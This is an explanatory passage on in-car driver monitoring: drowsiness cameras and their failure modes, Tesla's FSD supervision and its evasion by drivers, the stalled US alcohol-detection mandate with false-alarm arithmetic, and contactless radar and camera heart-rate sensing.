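Some eye-tracking software divides the height of the eye opening by its width and counts the eye as closed below a fixed ratio, such as 0.2. If two drivers have eyes 30 millimetres wide, one with an opening of 11 millimetres and the other with 7, their ratios are 0.37 and 0.23. If both squint and the opening shrinks by a fifth, the ratios fall to 0.29 and 0.19, and the software counts the second driver's eyes as closed.

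This error occurs in real cars. In 2022 a Chinese car blogger complained publicly that his XPeng had mistaken his narrow eyes for those of a sleeping driver. Such complaints don't show how often the error happens, and they come only from people who get false alarms. Drivers with unusually wide eyes may get no warning when they are sleepy, because the ratio can stay above 0.2 even when their eyelids are heavy, and these drivers have no reason to complain.

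Software can avoid a fixed threshold by learning each driver's normal eye opening at the start of the trip. But if a driver sets out tired, the software learns heavy eyelids as normal. The Commission allows this learning phase and does not count up to the first 30 minutes toward the pass mark.

Glasses can reflect the infrared lamp and hide the pupil behind a bright spot. Some sunglasses also block near-infrared light. When the camera cannot see the eyes, the software has to rely on head position, and the head may not drop until the driver is already asleep.

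Skin tone probably matters less in detecting drowsiness than in measuring pulse, because skin pigment absorbs much less near-infrared than visible light. It could still matter if the software learned to locate eyelids mostly from pictures of light-skinned people.

Deans and colleagues interviewed system suppliers and fleet operators, who said that cameras now work better on drivers with sunglasses, facial hair or masks, partly because suppliers have far more training data. The interviewees, including the suppliers, still found it challenging to make systems work for all drivers. These are impressions from people who sell or use the products, not measured error rates. The review also found no industry standard for testing driver monitoring in real-world use.

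Developers can easily overstate accuracy by testing on the people who supplied the training data. If they cut videos of 50 drivers into single images and assign these at random to training and testing, the same faces appear in both sets. The software can then score well by recognising what a particular person looks like when tired. To find out how well it will work for a buyer, developers have to test it on people whose images were all kept out of training. They should also test it with other cameras and in other cabins.

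The European test uses people from outside the development team, but ten participants can't represent all drivers. If 5% of drivers have a facial feature that causes detection errors, the chance that none of the ten has it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if one participant has the feature and the system never detects their sleepiness, an average detection rate of 45% among the other nine gives 40.5% overall, which is a pass. The Commission requires participants to match the vehicle's target buyers, giving a valid driving licence as an example, but does not mention eye shape, glasses or skin tone.

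### Asleep in a Tesla

On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers that NBC News had collected. Seventeen of the videos were posted in 2026. NBC also found 13 police citations issued to drivers in California (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD drives, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

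The videos do not show how common this is. People choose what to film and post, some scenes may be staged, and Popa describes the 43 drivers as "asleep or otherwise distracted". Nobody has published how often Tesla's camera detects a sleeping driver and stops the car, and such cases would be less likely to appear in videos of people asleep at motorway speed.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The car's data logs might show whether it was, and perhaps whether the car had warned him.

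Raja Krishnamoorthi asked for NHTSA's view of Tesla's cabin camera as a monitoring tool, including whether the agency had evaluated it with an obstructed lens, in poor visibility, or on drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. His office published the questions in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) and asked for answers by 30 September. CNA reported that neither Tesla nor the regulators immediately responded to requests for comment.

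Krishnamoorthi also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly added in a 2025 software update. FSD needs a driver to supervise it, and the message encourages drivers to take on that role when the car has detected that they are drowsy and so less fit for it. If a drowsy driver is going to keep driving anyway, software that holds the lane may well prevent some crashes, but stopping to rest is safer than driving drowsy with or without FSD.

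Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a manual page for the Model S, describes a "Take a break" warning that runs above 65 km/h after ten minutes of driving, and only when Self-Driving (FSD) is not engaged. If both features work as described, a driver who turns on FSD because of drowsiness also turns off the drowsiness warning. FSD has its own attention monitoring, but it checks mainly for looking away and for handheld devices. The European rules permit this gap because the Commission lets manufacturers define situations in which the drowsiness system turns itself off.

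Tesla says the driver remains responsible. Its manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that FSD needs a fully attentive driver and that owners cannot disable the camera monitoring. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, FSD switches off for the rest of the trip. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and pulls over. Each switch-off for ignored warnings counts as a "strikeout", and five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension. Tesla cancels a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who got one every four days could collect about 90 a year without being suspended.

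Tesla has also promised fewer warnings. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about two statements from August 2025, one that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and another that the system was moving towards fewer "nags".

The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and five more EU countries have recognised its certificate, according to Popa. Drivers there have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before using it. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot see how the authority tested the monitoring of sleepy drivers.

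### What a blocked camera should mean

Insurance Journal (2022) reported that when Consumer Reports blocked a Tesla's cabin camera in late 2021, the car neither warned the driver nor slowed down. It in effect treated the driver as attentive, which gives drivers a simple way to avoid being monitored.

When the camera's view is blocked, the driver's state is unknown. A car that always assumed the driver was inattentive would keep warning people in sunglasses who are watching the road, and many of them would look for ways around the warnings. How the car should respond depends on why it can't see the driver.

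Suppose drivers fall asleep in 10 of 10,000 trips with partial automation. The driver has covered the lens in 5 of those 10 trips, and something covers it by accident in 20 of the others. A covered lens raises the probability of a sleeping driver from 0.1% to 20%, which easily justifies refusing to start the system or handing back control. If 5 of the 10 sleepers and 2,000 of the other drivers wear sunglasses, sunglasses raise the probability only to about 0.25%, which justifies looking for other evidence but not disabling the system. These numbers are invented, but the difference is likely to be real, because few attentive drivers cover the camera and many wear sunglasses.

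Tesla now similarly distinguishes between a blocked camera and a driver wearing sunglasses. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Updates Owner's Manual* describes a warning in the manual that blocking the cabin camera causes errors and prevents FSD from engaging. Sunglasses do not stop the monitoring, and Tesla states that the camera does not need a full view of the eyes. If the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the steering wheel. However, drivers told NBC they had evaded the monitoring by wearing sunglasses or obstructing the camera. They may have used older software or covered the lens only partly.

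A driver's response to a request for steering force is better evidence of wakefulness than torque the car registers without a prompt, because the driver has to notice the message and act on it. But the driver can still fall asleep between requests. If requests came every 30 seconds, a driver who dozed off just after responding would travel more than 900 metres at 110 km/h before missing the next one.

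When a sensor is blocked, the Commission's drowsiness rule requires only a constant visual signal. This tells an alert driver that the camera is dirty, but a sleeping driver will not see it. Under partial automation, the car therefore also needs to sound an alarm and, if nobody responds, slow down and stop.

According to Popa, some owners have put a doll's head or a photograph of themselves in front of the lens. The camera then has a clear view of a face with open eyes, so a check for blocked sensors does not detect the trick. Software could look for blinks and small head movements, which a photograph lacks, or compare the head's movement with the car's. Asking the driver to apply force to the steering wheel would also expose the trick, if the car does this even when the camera system classifies the driver as attentive.

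## Alcohol sensors and the United States mandate

The NTSB estimated that the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash had about twice the legal limit of alcohol in her blood, and nothing in her car measured it. In 2023, 12,429 people in the United States died in crashes in which at least one driver was at or above that limit, 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood. They made up about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The figure for 2024 was 11,904, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

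A 2021 law directs NHTSA to require technology in new cars that stops drunk drivers. Alcohol should be easier to detect than sleepiness, because a blood test provides a ground truth. But drivers are sober on almost every trip, so even a very accurate sensor could stop more sober people than drunk ones.

### What Section 24220 requires

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave NHTSA three years from 15 November 2021 to issue a safety standard for new passenger vehicles. Cars can meet the Act's definition by monitoring the driver's performance and "accurately" identifying whether the driver may be impaired, by detecting a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, or by combining the two. The definition sets no numerical threshold for performance monitoring.

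On either route, the technology has to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action from anyone in the car. This rules out the ignition interlocks that convicted drunk drivers have to blow into before the engine starts. The technology also has to be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation, so a warning light on its own does not qualify.

The deadline passed in November 2024 without a standard. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the general requirements of US vehicle safety law, such as being practicable and having objective tests.

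NHTSA has taken only one preliminary step, publishing a request for information in January 2024. Congress also asked for a report at least once a year, including an expected date for the standard. The February 2026 report came 14 months after the previous one and gives no expected date. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column against the mandate, pointed out that there were still no regulations in October 2026.

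### Alcohol in the breath

Since 2008, NHTSA has developed alcohol sensors with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit. Their programme, the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), has a breath sensor and a touch sensor.

The breath sensor draws in air from in front of the driver and shines infrared light through it. Alcohol absorbs infrared at about 9.5 micrometres, so the more alcohol the air contains, the less light at that wavelength reaches the detector.

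The breath of a driver at the legal limit contains about 210 parts per million of alcohol vapour, which cabin air dilutes before it reaches the sensor. At twentyfold dilution, only about 10 parts per million remain, and the sensor cannot distinguish a drunk driver's diluted breath from the undiluted breath of someone who has had a sip of beer.

To work out the dilution, the sensor also measures carbon dioxide, which absorbs at about 4.3 micrometres. Exhaled air is roughly 4.5% carbon dioxide and outdoor air about 0.04%, so the rise in carbon dioxide shows how much of the sample is breath:

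breath alcohol = measured alcohol × (CO₂ in breath − CO₂ in cabin air) / (CO₂ in sample − CO₂ in cabin air)

The software has to assume or estimate how much carbon dioxide is in pure breath and in the cabin air, and both amounts vary. If the air in a cabin that has been closed for a while contains 1,000 parts per million but the software assumes 420, it counts some of the cabin's carbon dioxide as breath, underestimates the dilution and reads a driver at 0.08 as 0.064. If a driver's breath contains 4% carbon dioxide but the software assumes 4.5%, it overestimates the dilution and reads a true 0.07 as 0.079.

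Other people's breath is harder to correct for. If half the breath in a sample comes from a sober driver and half from a passenger at 0.16, the sensor reports 0.08. Hand sanitiser adds alcohol but no carbon dioxide, so the calculated value is far too high.

A driver who breathes straight at the sensor from close up avoids much of this. Several state highway safety offices are testing cars with DADSS sensors of that type, which NHTSA calls "directed". The test cars detect the presence of alcohol, and NHTSA is using the data to make the system work passively. No car in production can passively determine whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is 0.08 or above.

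### Alcohol through the skin

The touch sensor uses *tissue spectroscopy*. A lamp in a surface such as the start button sends near-infrared light into the fingertip, where it scatters, and some of it returns to a detector. Water, fat, protein and alcohol each absorb a different pattern of wavelengths. Software estimates the alcohol level by comparing the returning light with measurements from people whose blood alcohol levels were known from tests.

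A touch sensor measures alcohol through the fingertip, so passengers' breath and cabin air do not affect the reading. However, the alcohol signal is faint. At the legal limit, blood contains about a thousand times as much water as alcohol by weight, and water absorbs strongly at the same wavelengths. Water's absorption also shifts with temperature, so the software has to separate the effect of a cold finger from that of alcohol. Alcohol reaches the fluid in the skin later than the blood, so the reading lags while a driver's level is still rising. The car also has to check that the driver, and not a sober passenger, pressed the button.

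### Impairment from eyes, face and steering

Cameras and steering sensors monitor drivers for the effects of alcohol. Drunk drivers tend to scan the road less, react more slowly and weave more within the lane. Software can learn these patterns from recordings of people driving sober and drunk, much as drowsiness systems learn the signs of sleepiness.

The signs of alcohol impairment overlap with those of sleepiness, illness and distraction. Lane centring also hides weaving, as it does with tired drivers. In its previous report to Congress, from December 2024 and also called *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA said it was unknown how useful vehicle movements are for identifying alcohol impairment.

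This approach is attractive because many new cars already have the camera. *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, a fact sheet from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, estimates that adding alcohol detection to an existing driver monitoring system could cost as little as a few dollars per vehicle, compared with an initial $150 to $200 for the DADSS breath sensor.

### What tests have measured

For its 2024 report, NHTSA drew on a review of 331 technologies. The reviewers found no commercial product that could estimate a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during driving. Breath and touch sensors were the most developed. At the time, the DADSS programme expected a breath sensor that could measure an alcohol concentration of 0.08 to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025, and installation in cars to take another 18 to 24 months. In February 2026, NHTSA wrote that the sensors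 were not ready for vehicles sold to the public.

Neither report gives a measured error rate for a DADSS sensor, so outsiders cannot compare the sensors with the programme's specification. The specification calls for a standard deviation of 0.0003 g/dL at the legal limit and a reading in about a third of a second. A sensor that precise would read a true 0.079 g/dL as 0.08 or more about once in 2,300 tests.

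Published figures for detecting alcohol with cameras come from small experiments. In *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction*, Koch and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a simulator sober and after drinking, and trained software on their eye and head movements. The software's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen drunk drive as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sober one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1. It scored 0.88 for any alcohol and 0.79 for levels above 0.05 g/dL.

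A score of 0.79 is far too low to justify disabling a car. If the software's intoxication ratings for sober and drunk drives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of sober drives would catch about 31% of drunk ones. A stricter threshold that flags only one sober drive in a thousand would catch about 3%.

*Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment Assessment* (Keshtkaran et al., 2024) used ordinary video of 60 drivers' faces to classify them as sober, moderately drunk or severely drunk, with 75% accuracy. Neither experiment covers the variety of drivers, cabins and reasons for odd behaviour found on real roads, and that variety would probably lower the scores. Companies that sell driver monitoring may have better software, but NHTSA knew of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy, and of no independent test of such a capability.

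### Why most alarms could be false

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year in the United States. If each episode is one trip, the base rate is 0.056%, or about one trip in 1,800.

A system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9% would miss 127,000 of the 127 million impaired trips a year. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 226.9 billion sober trips, or 227 million. Only 36% of its 354 million alarms would be correct. The United States has somewhat more than 230 million licensed drivers, so the average driver would get about one false alarm a year.

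The table shows the effect of specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 99.9%.

| Specificity | False alarms a year | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 6.2 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 620,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 22.7 million | 62,000 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 98% |

Sensitivity has much less effect than specificity on the share of alarms that are correct. If a system detected only half of impaired trips but had a specificity of 99.99%, 74% of its alarms would still be correct, and it would stop more than 60 million drunk trips a year.

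These totals are rough. The trip count is for 2022, while the episode count is for 2020, a pandemic year, and comes from a survey in which people reported their own drinking and driving. Some people who drove after too many drinks may not have been above 0.08, and others may not have admitted it. If there were actually three times as many impaired trips, 63% of alarms at 99.9% accuracy would be correct.

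NHTSA refers to "99.9 percent detection accuracy" without separating sensitivity from specificity. If accuracy means the share of all trips classified correctly, a device that never raised an alarm would score 99.94%, because it would misclassify only the impaired trips.

### "Millions to tens of millions"

NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false alarms and misses. It does not explain how it reached that estimate, and applying a 0.1% error rate to its own trip count gives 227 million errors. Fix and other opponents quote the "millions", which makes their case look weaker than the 227 million figure would.

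The agency may have had the early years in mind, because a standard would apply only to new cars. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 285 million on the road. If new vehicles made as many trips as the average vehicle, they would account for about 5.6% of all trips after one year and cause about 13 million false alarms annually. The annual number of false alarms would pass 100 million in the eighth year.

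Carmakers have also understated the problem. In 2024 comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote that one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers each day. At 227 billion trips a year, that error rate would mean about 62,000 drivers a day. *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, an Associated Press story in The Independent, quotes the Alliance's comments.

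### Errors near the legal limit

The calculation assumes that every sober trip has the same chance of a false alarm. That may be roughly true of a camera, but random error in an alcohol sensor mostly causes wrong results when the driver's true level is close to the limit. The table shows how often a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.005 g/dL would raise an alarm at different true alcohol levels, if its errors follow a bell curve.

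| True level (g/dL) | Alarm set at 0.08 | Alarm set at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | practically never | practically never |
| 0.06 | 0.003% | practically never |
| 0.07 | 2.3% | practically never |
| 0.075 | 16% | practically never |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 0.09 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.10 | 99.997% | 50% |
| 0.15 | practically always | practically always |

If a driver's true alcohol concentration is 0.07, the limit is two standard deviations away, so about 2% of readings exceed it. A driver who has not drunk is 16 standard deviations below the limit, so random error will practically never lock them out. False alarms for such drivers come from other causes, such as a passenger's breath, sanitiser or a faulty part.

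This could also explain NHTSA's lower figure. If drivers made a hypothetical one billion trips a year with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07, the 2.3% error rate would produce 23 million false alarms. The public might mind these errors less because the drivers would be under the legal limit but not entirely sober.

Raising the threshold to 0.10 would spare nearly all of them but let through most drivers between 0.08 and 0.10. Much of the benefit would remain, because about two thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a driver at 0.15 or above. However, the law specifies 0.08, so Congress might need to change it before NHTSA could allow a higher threshold.

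The table covers only random error. If a driver's breath contains unusually little carbon dioxide, the sensor would overestimate their alcohol level on every trip, and they might face repeated lockouts after a single glass of wine.

### Ready or not

NHTSA says it is committed to issuing a standard, but that error rates near the legal limit are still unacceptably high. It also has to write a test whose result any manufacturer can predict. For breath sensors, it has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's exhalation. It needs to study how a car's cabin affects the measurement, but no production cars have breath or touch sensors. Carmakers have little reason to install them before they know what the test will require.

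The industry experts NHTSA cites say that no technology has proven reliable enough to support a requirement, especially one that restricts use of the car.

MADD disagrees. It says the technology already exists, and points out that DADSS gave carmakers its breath sensor design in 2025. Seeing Machines, a supplier of driver monitoring, announced in September 2025 that its cameras could detect alcohol impairment. Its rival Smart Eye said in January 2026 that two Japanese car models would have its alcohol detection system in 2028. These announcements show that suppliers expect to sell such systems, but they give no error rates. A system that only warns drivers can sell well with a false positive rate far too high for one that disables cars.

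MADD cites an IIHS estimate that alcohol detection in every car would save more than 10,000 lives a year. The benefit would build up slowly as new cars replaced old ones, with about 550 lives saved in the first year if new cars accounted for 5.6% of trips. Starting a year later would delay the whole build-up by a year, so over the following decades about 10,000 fewer lives would be saved, equal to one year of the full benefit. This assumes that the sensors work, drunk drivers do not keep older cars for longer, and nobody disables the system.

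The NTSB has recommended alcohol detection in all new vehicles since 2022, following its investigation of a head-on crash near Avenal, California, that killed the impaired driver, the other driver and seven children. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver in 2019 and whose family name is in the law's title, told the Associated Press that she hears carmakers' requests for more time as "More people need to die before we're willing to fix this." The driver who killed her relatives was at almost four times the legal limit, a level that even a crude alcohol sensor could distinguish from sobriety.

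### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said it would let the government control cars. The definition in Section 24220 contains nothing about remote control or sending data to anyone, and MADD says it rejects any technology that gives the government access. However, the definition does not forbid carmakers from storing the data.

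The objections about errors are stronger. Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) quotes Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, who called the dashboard "your judge, your jury, and your executioner" and asked how a driver could appeal. The outlet's column *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026) complains that the law sets no time limit for a lockout and requires no human review. It warns that fatigue, medication, diabetes or a neurological disorder could trigger a lockout.

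Those conditions are mainly a problem for cameras and steering analysis. A person with a tremor who has not been drinking has no alcohol in the breath or skin. The same is true of the mother in Massie's example, who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet.

The column favors ignition interlocks for convicted offenders, and the base rate of drunk driving in that group supports part of the argument. If convicted offenders drove drunk on 5% of trips (an invented figure), 98% of alarms from a 99.9% accurate system would be correct. But interlocks limited to this group can't stop drunk drivers who haven't been convicted.

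Congress has voted on the law several times in 2026. In January the House rejected Massie's attempt to block its funding, 268 to 164, with 57 Republicans opposing him and four Democrats supporting him. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, then tried to strike the section from the law during the House transportation committee's debate on a new infrastructure bill, but lost 27 to 37, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*.

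Opponents had more success in the House committee that writes spending bills. On 4 June it approved, by 34 to 27, a 2027 transport budget that blocks money for the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, NHTSA may still study technology to prevent drunk driving, but not systems that monitor "biometric, or behavioral data" in the vehicle. Read literally, that would exclude driver-facing cameras and probably breath and touch sensors, leaving little to study.

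The block is not law. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Senate appropriators released their own version of the transport budget on 16 November, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Push FAA to Accelerate Air Traffic Control Modernization*. The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

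### Matching the response to the error rate

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. NHTSA values the deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2023 at $165 billion, or about $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips. A system with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity wrongly stops 1.8 sober drivers for each drunk one. If it prevented all these deaths, it would be worth having as long as a false lockout cost less than about $730 on average. At 99% specificity, the figure drops to about $73.

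A missed hour of work might cost less than $730, but a missed trip to hospital would not. Drivers also do not judge a car by national averages. From 1973, new cars in the United States would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device saved lives, but drivers hated it so much that Congress banned the requirement in 1974.

Carmakers can reduce the harm from errors by making the response milder or by checking again before a severe one. NHTSA is studying warning lights for alcohol impairment. A mistaken warning barely inconveniences a sober driver, but a drunk driver can ignore a correct one, and the law requires more than a warning.

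A second test would greatly reduce false lockouts if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two independent tests, each with a specificity of 99.9%, would cut false lockouts from 227 million a year to about 227,000 and still catch 99.8% of drunk drivers. In practice, some causes of error persist between tests. If one false alarm in five recurred because a drunk passenger was still in the car, about 45 million false lockouts a year would remain, and 74% of all lockouts would be correct. Using a touch test after the breath test would avoid this repeated error.

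The second test could also ask the driver to blow at the sensor. Sober drivers would do this only after a false alarm, so the system would remain passive on nearly every trip, though NHTSA has not said whether this design would satisfy the law. The second test would give drivers a quick form of the appeal that Massie wants.

Capping the car's speed is another option, since the law allows a car to "limit" operation. A car held to 25 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 50, and a wrongly flagged driver could still get home on local streets. But a car going that slowly on a motorway is a hazard.

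Intervention is easiest before the car moves, when NHTSA considers preventing or limiting movement likely to be effective, but detection sometimes comes later. Blood alcohol can keep rising for an hour or so after the last drink, so a driver who sets out at 0.06 may pass 0.08 on the way. Cameras and steering analysis, the least accurate method, need some minutes of driving to judge performance, so they would usually flag a driver when a safe response is hardest.

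NHTSA warns that a car stopped in its lane could be hit by another vehicle, and that an impaired driver could end up stranded in an unfamiliar place. The San Antonio crash, in which the driver of the stationary Honda was intoxicated, is an example of the first danger. Cars with lane centring could steer to the shoulder and stop, as Tesla's do when a driver ignores repeated warnings. But with only 36% of alarms correct, nearly two out of three drivers stopped this way would be sober, and a motorway shoulder is a dangerous place to wait for help.

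## Measuring breathing and heartbeat without contact

Cabin sensors can measure breathing and heartbeat without touching anyone. Developers want to use them to detect when a driver has fallen ill or a child has been left in a parked car. One radar in the roof could in principle do both. Detecting the child is physically easier because the car is still, whereas a moving car shakes its driver far more than a heartbeat does.

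### Radar

The *phase* of a radar echo is its position in the wave's cycle, and it depends on how far the wave has travelled. If a person's chest moves a distance d towards the radar, the wave's path shortens by 2d, because the wave travels there and back. Each wavelength λ of path corresponds to a full cycle of 2π radians, so the phase changes by

Δφ = 2π × 2d/λ = 4πd/λ

The Toyota Sienna has a 60-gigahertz radar above its roof lining to detect movement in the rear seats, according to Just Auto's *Toyota Sienna gets millimetre wave radar rear seat reminder*. At that frequency the wavelength is 5 mm. The movement sizes in the table are typical values.

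| Movement | Distance | Phase change |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, at the surface of the chest | 0.1 mm | 0.25 radians |
| Breathing | 4 mm | 10 radians |
| Vehicle vibration | 1 mm | 2.5 radians |

In a parked car with the engine off, hardly anything moves except the occupants. A newborn's chest moves less than an adult's, but even 1 mm of movement shifts the signal's phase by 2.5 radians. A sleeping newborn breathes about 30 times a minute, so 15 seconds of data contain seven or eight breaths, and the software doesn't need to find the heartbeat.

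The radar measures the distance from the roof to the driver's chest. On the road, vibration changes this distance because the seat cushion compresses and the upper body sways. A 1 mm shift changes the phase of the radar signal ten times as much as a heartbeat does. Software can filter out movements that are faster or slower than the pulse, but a car body typically bounces on its springs 60 to 120 times a minute, which is also the usual range of heart rates.

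Breathing also interferes with measuring the heartbeat. The chest doesn't move in a perfect sine wave, so a driver who breathes 15 times a minute also produces weaker overtones at 30, 45, 60 and 75 cycles a minute. An overtone 2.5% as large as the breathing movement is as large as the movement caused by the heartbeat.

Tesla engineer Lars Moravy says the cabin radar in the new Model Y can measure occupants' heart rates, according to Notebookcheck. Doing this is much easier in a parked car than on a motorway.

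### Reading the pulse from a face

A camera can measure the pulse by *remote photoplethysmography*. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the skin, and blood absorbs green light strongly, so the skin darkens slightly, usually by well under 1%, and then brightens again. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a face at 140 might vary by half a level, which is smaller than the noise in a single pixel. Software therefore averages thousands of skin pixels and looks for a regular rhythm in the result.

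Anything else that changes the brightness of the face can hide or imitate the rhythm of the heartbeat. Talking and turning the head change how light falls on the skin. A car doing 50 km/h past trees 10 metres apart crosses about 83 shadows a minute, which is a plausible heart rate.

Sunlight can also saturate the pixels, as it does in road cameras, and saturated pixels carry no pulse signal. Ordinary auto-exposure makes this worse because it aims for a medium-grey image overall. The dark roof and rear seats fill much of the image, so it exposes for too long and the face turns white. *Optimize-at-Capture* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets the exposure from the face instead. The camera takes images in groups of three, the first with a short exposure and the second with a long one. If the face measures 70 after 8 milliseconds and 166 after 20 (invented values), it brightens by 8 levels per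 millisecond, so the third exposure should last 16.75 milliseconds to reach the target of 140. The software measures the pulse from the third image in each group.

Near-infrared cameras avoid much of the trouble with sunlight, so their picture is steadier, and many cars already have one facing the driver. However, blood absorbs much less light at 850 to 940 nanometres than it does in the green range, so each heartbeat changes the brightness of the skin less and the pulse signal is weaker.

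Skin tone affects the signal because the pigment melanin absorbs green light on its way to the blood vessels and back. Suppose a darker face returns a third as much light as a paler one. At the same exposure, the pulse signal falls to a third, but the random variation in the photon count falls only by a factor of √3, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops by about 40%. A longer exposure recovers only part of this loss, because light reflected off the surface of the skin carries no pulse and makes up a larger share of what the camera receives from darker skin. Near-infrared light would narrow the gap between skin tones because melanin absorbs less of it, but it also weakens the pulse signal for everyone.

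### Results from moving cars

For *PhysDrive* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues recorded 48 drivers on public roads in Guangzhou with a radar, a colour camera and a near-infrared camera. Each drove for about 30 minutes on smooth, congested and bumpy roads, sometimes sitting quietly and sometimes talking. For comparison, electrodes measured the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) and a belt measured breathing. Wang, Cai and colleagues compared exposure settings on another 48 drivers, in Shenzhen and Qingdao, and also checked the results against a chest ECG.

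The table shows average error in beats per minute (bpm). For comparison, it includes an indoor result that Wang, Yang and colleagues cite for the software that did best with their colour camera.

| Measurement | Average error | Correlation with reference | Time within 5 bpm of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysDrive*: radar | 3.65 bpm | 0.97 | – |
| *PhysDrive*: colour camera | 6.29 bpm | 0.61 | – |
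| *PhysDrive*: near-infrared camera | 10.69 bpm | 0.12 | – |
| *Optimize-at-Capture*: auto-exposure | 14.10 bpm | – | 24.9% |
| *Optimize-at-Capture*: fixed short exposure | 10.02 bpm | – | 49.4% |
| *Optimize-at-Capture*: exposure set from the face | 7.79 bpm | – | 57.2% |
| Indoors: colour camera | 2.1 bpm | 0.99 | – |

An error of 10 bpm is worse than it sounds, because most drivers' heart rates are fairly close to the average. If a measurement's correlation with the true heart rate is r, its root-mean-square error can't be below SD × √(1 − r²), where SD is the standard deviation of the true heart rates. The colour camera in *PhysDrive* had a root-mean-square error of 8.93 bpm and a correlation of 0.61, so the standard deviation was at most 8.93/√(1 − 0.61²), or about 11 bpm. If the heart rates followed a bell curve, a program that ignored the camera and always answered with the average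 would have been wrong by about 9 bpm or less on average. The near-infrared camera did worse than that. The same program would be within 5 bpm at least 35% of the time, which is more often than auto-exposure was in the other study, if that study's drivers varied about as much.

The two colour-camera results are closer than they look. The 6.29 bpm error comes from a neural network trained on other drivers in the same dataset. Conventional algorithms, which are not trained, had errors of more than 12 bpm on the *PhysDrive* video. A small part of the camera error may also come from the reference, because the networks learned the shape of the pulse from a fingertip sensor. Wang, Cai and colleagues had rejected such sensors after finding them unreliable when drivers turned the wheel.

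Accuracy depended heavily on driving conditions. In one seven-minute drive with ordinary changes of light, the exposure method of Wang, Cai and colleagues was off by 0.81 bpm and stayed within 5 bpm 98.8% of the time. On a rainy evening it did worse than auto-exposure, because it takes 45 images a second, which limits each exposure to 22 milliseconds, while auto-exposure could use 67. Software trained on indoor video also did badly at night in *PhysDrive*, where one network was off by almost 12 bpm and its readings were essentially unrelated to the drivers' true heart rates.

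The radar error was only about 13% higher on bumpy roads than on smooth, empty ones, less than the phase calculation might suggest. The software had ten seconds of data for each estimate and had been trained on data from other people in the same types of car on the same kinds of road. But when Wang, Yang and colleagues had it reconstruct the ECG curve and calculated the heart rate from that, the error rose to 33.87 bpm. They attribute this to imperfect synchronisation, as their devices' clocks could differ by up to a second. Another possibility is that the network estimates a likely heart rate from the overall pattern of movement without locating individual beats. That could work well for healthy drivers but fail for someone with an irregular heartbeat.

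Neither study is enough to determine how well the cameras work across skin tones. Wang, Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation because most of their participants were of East Asian descent.

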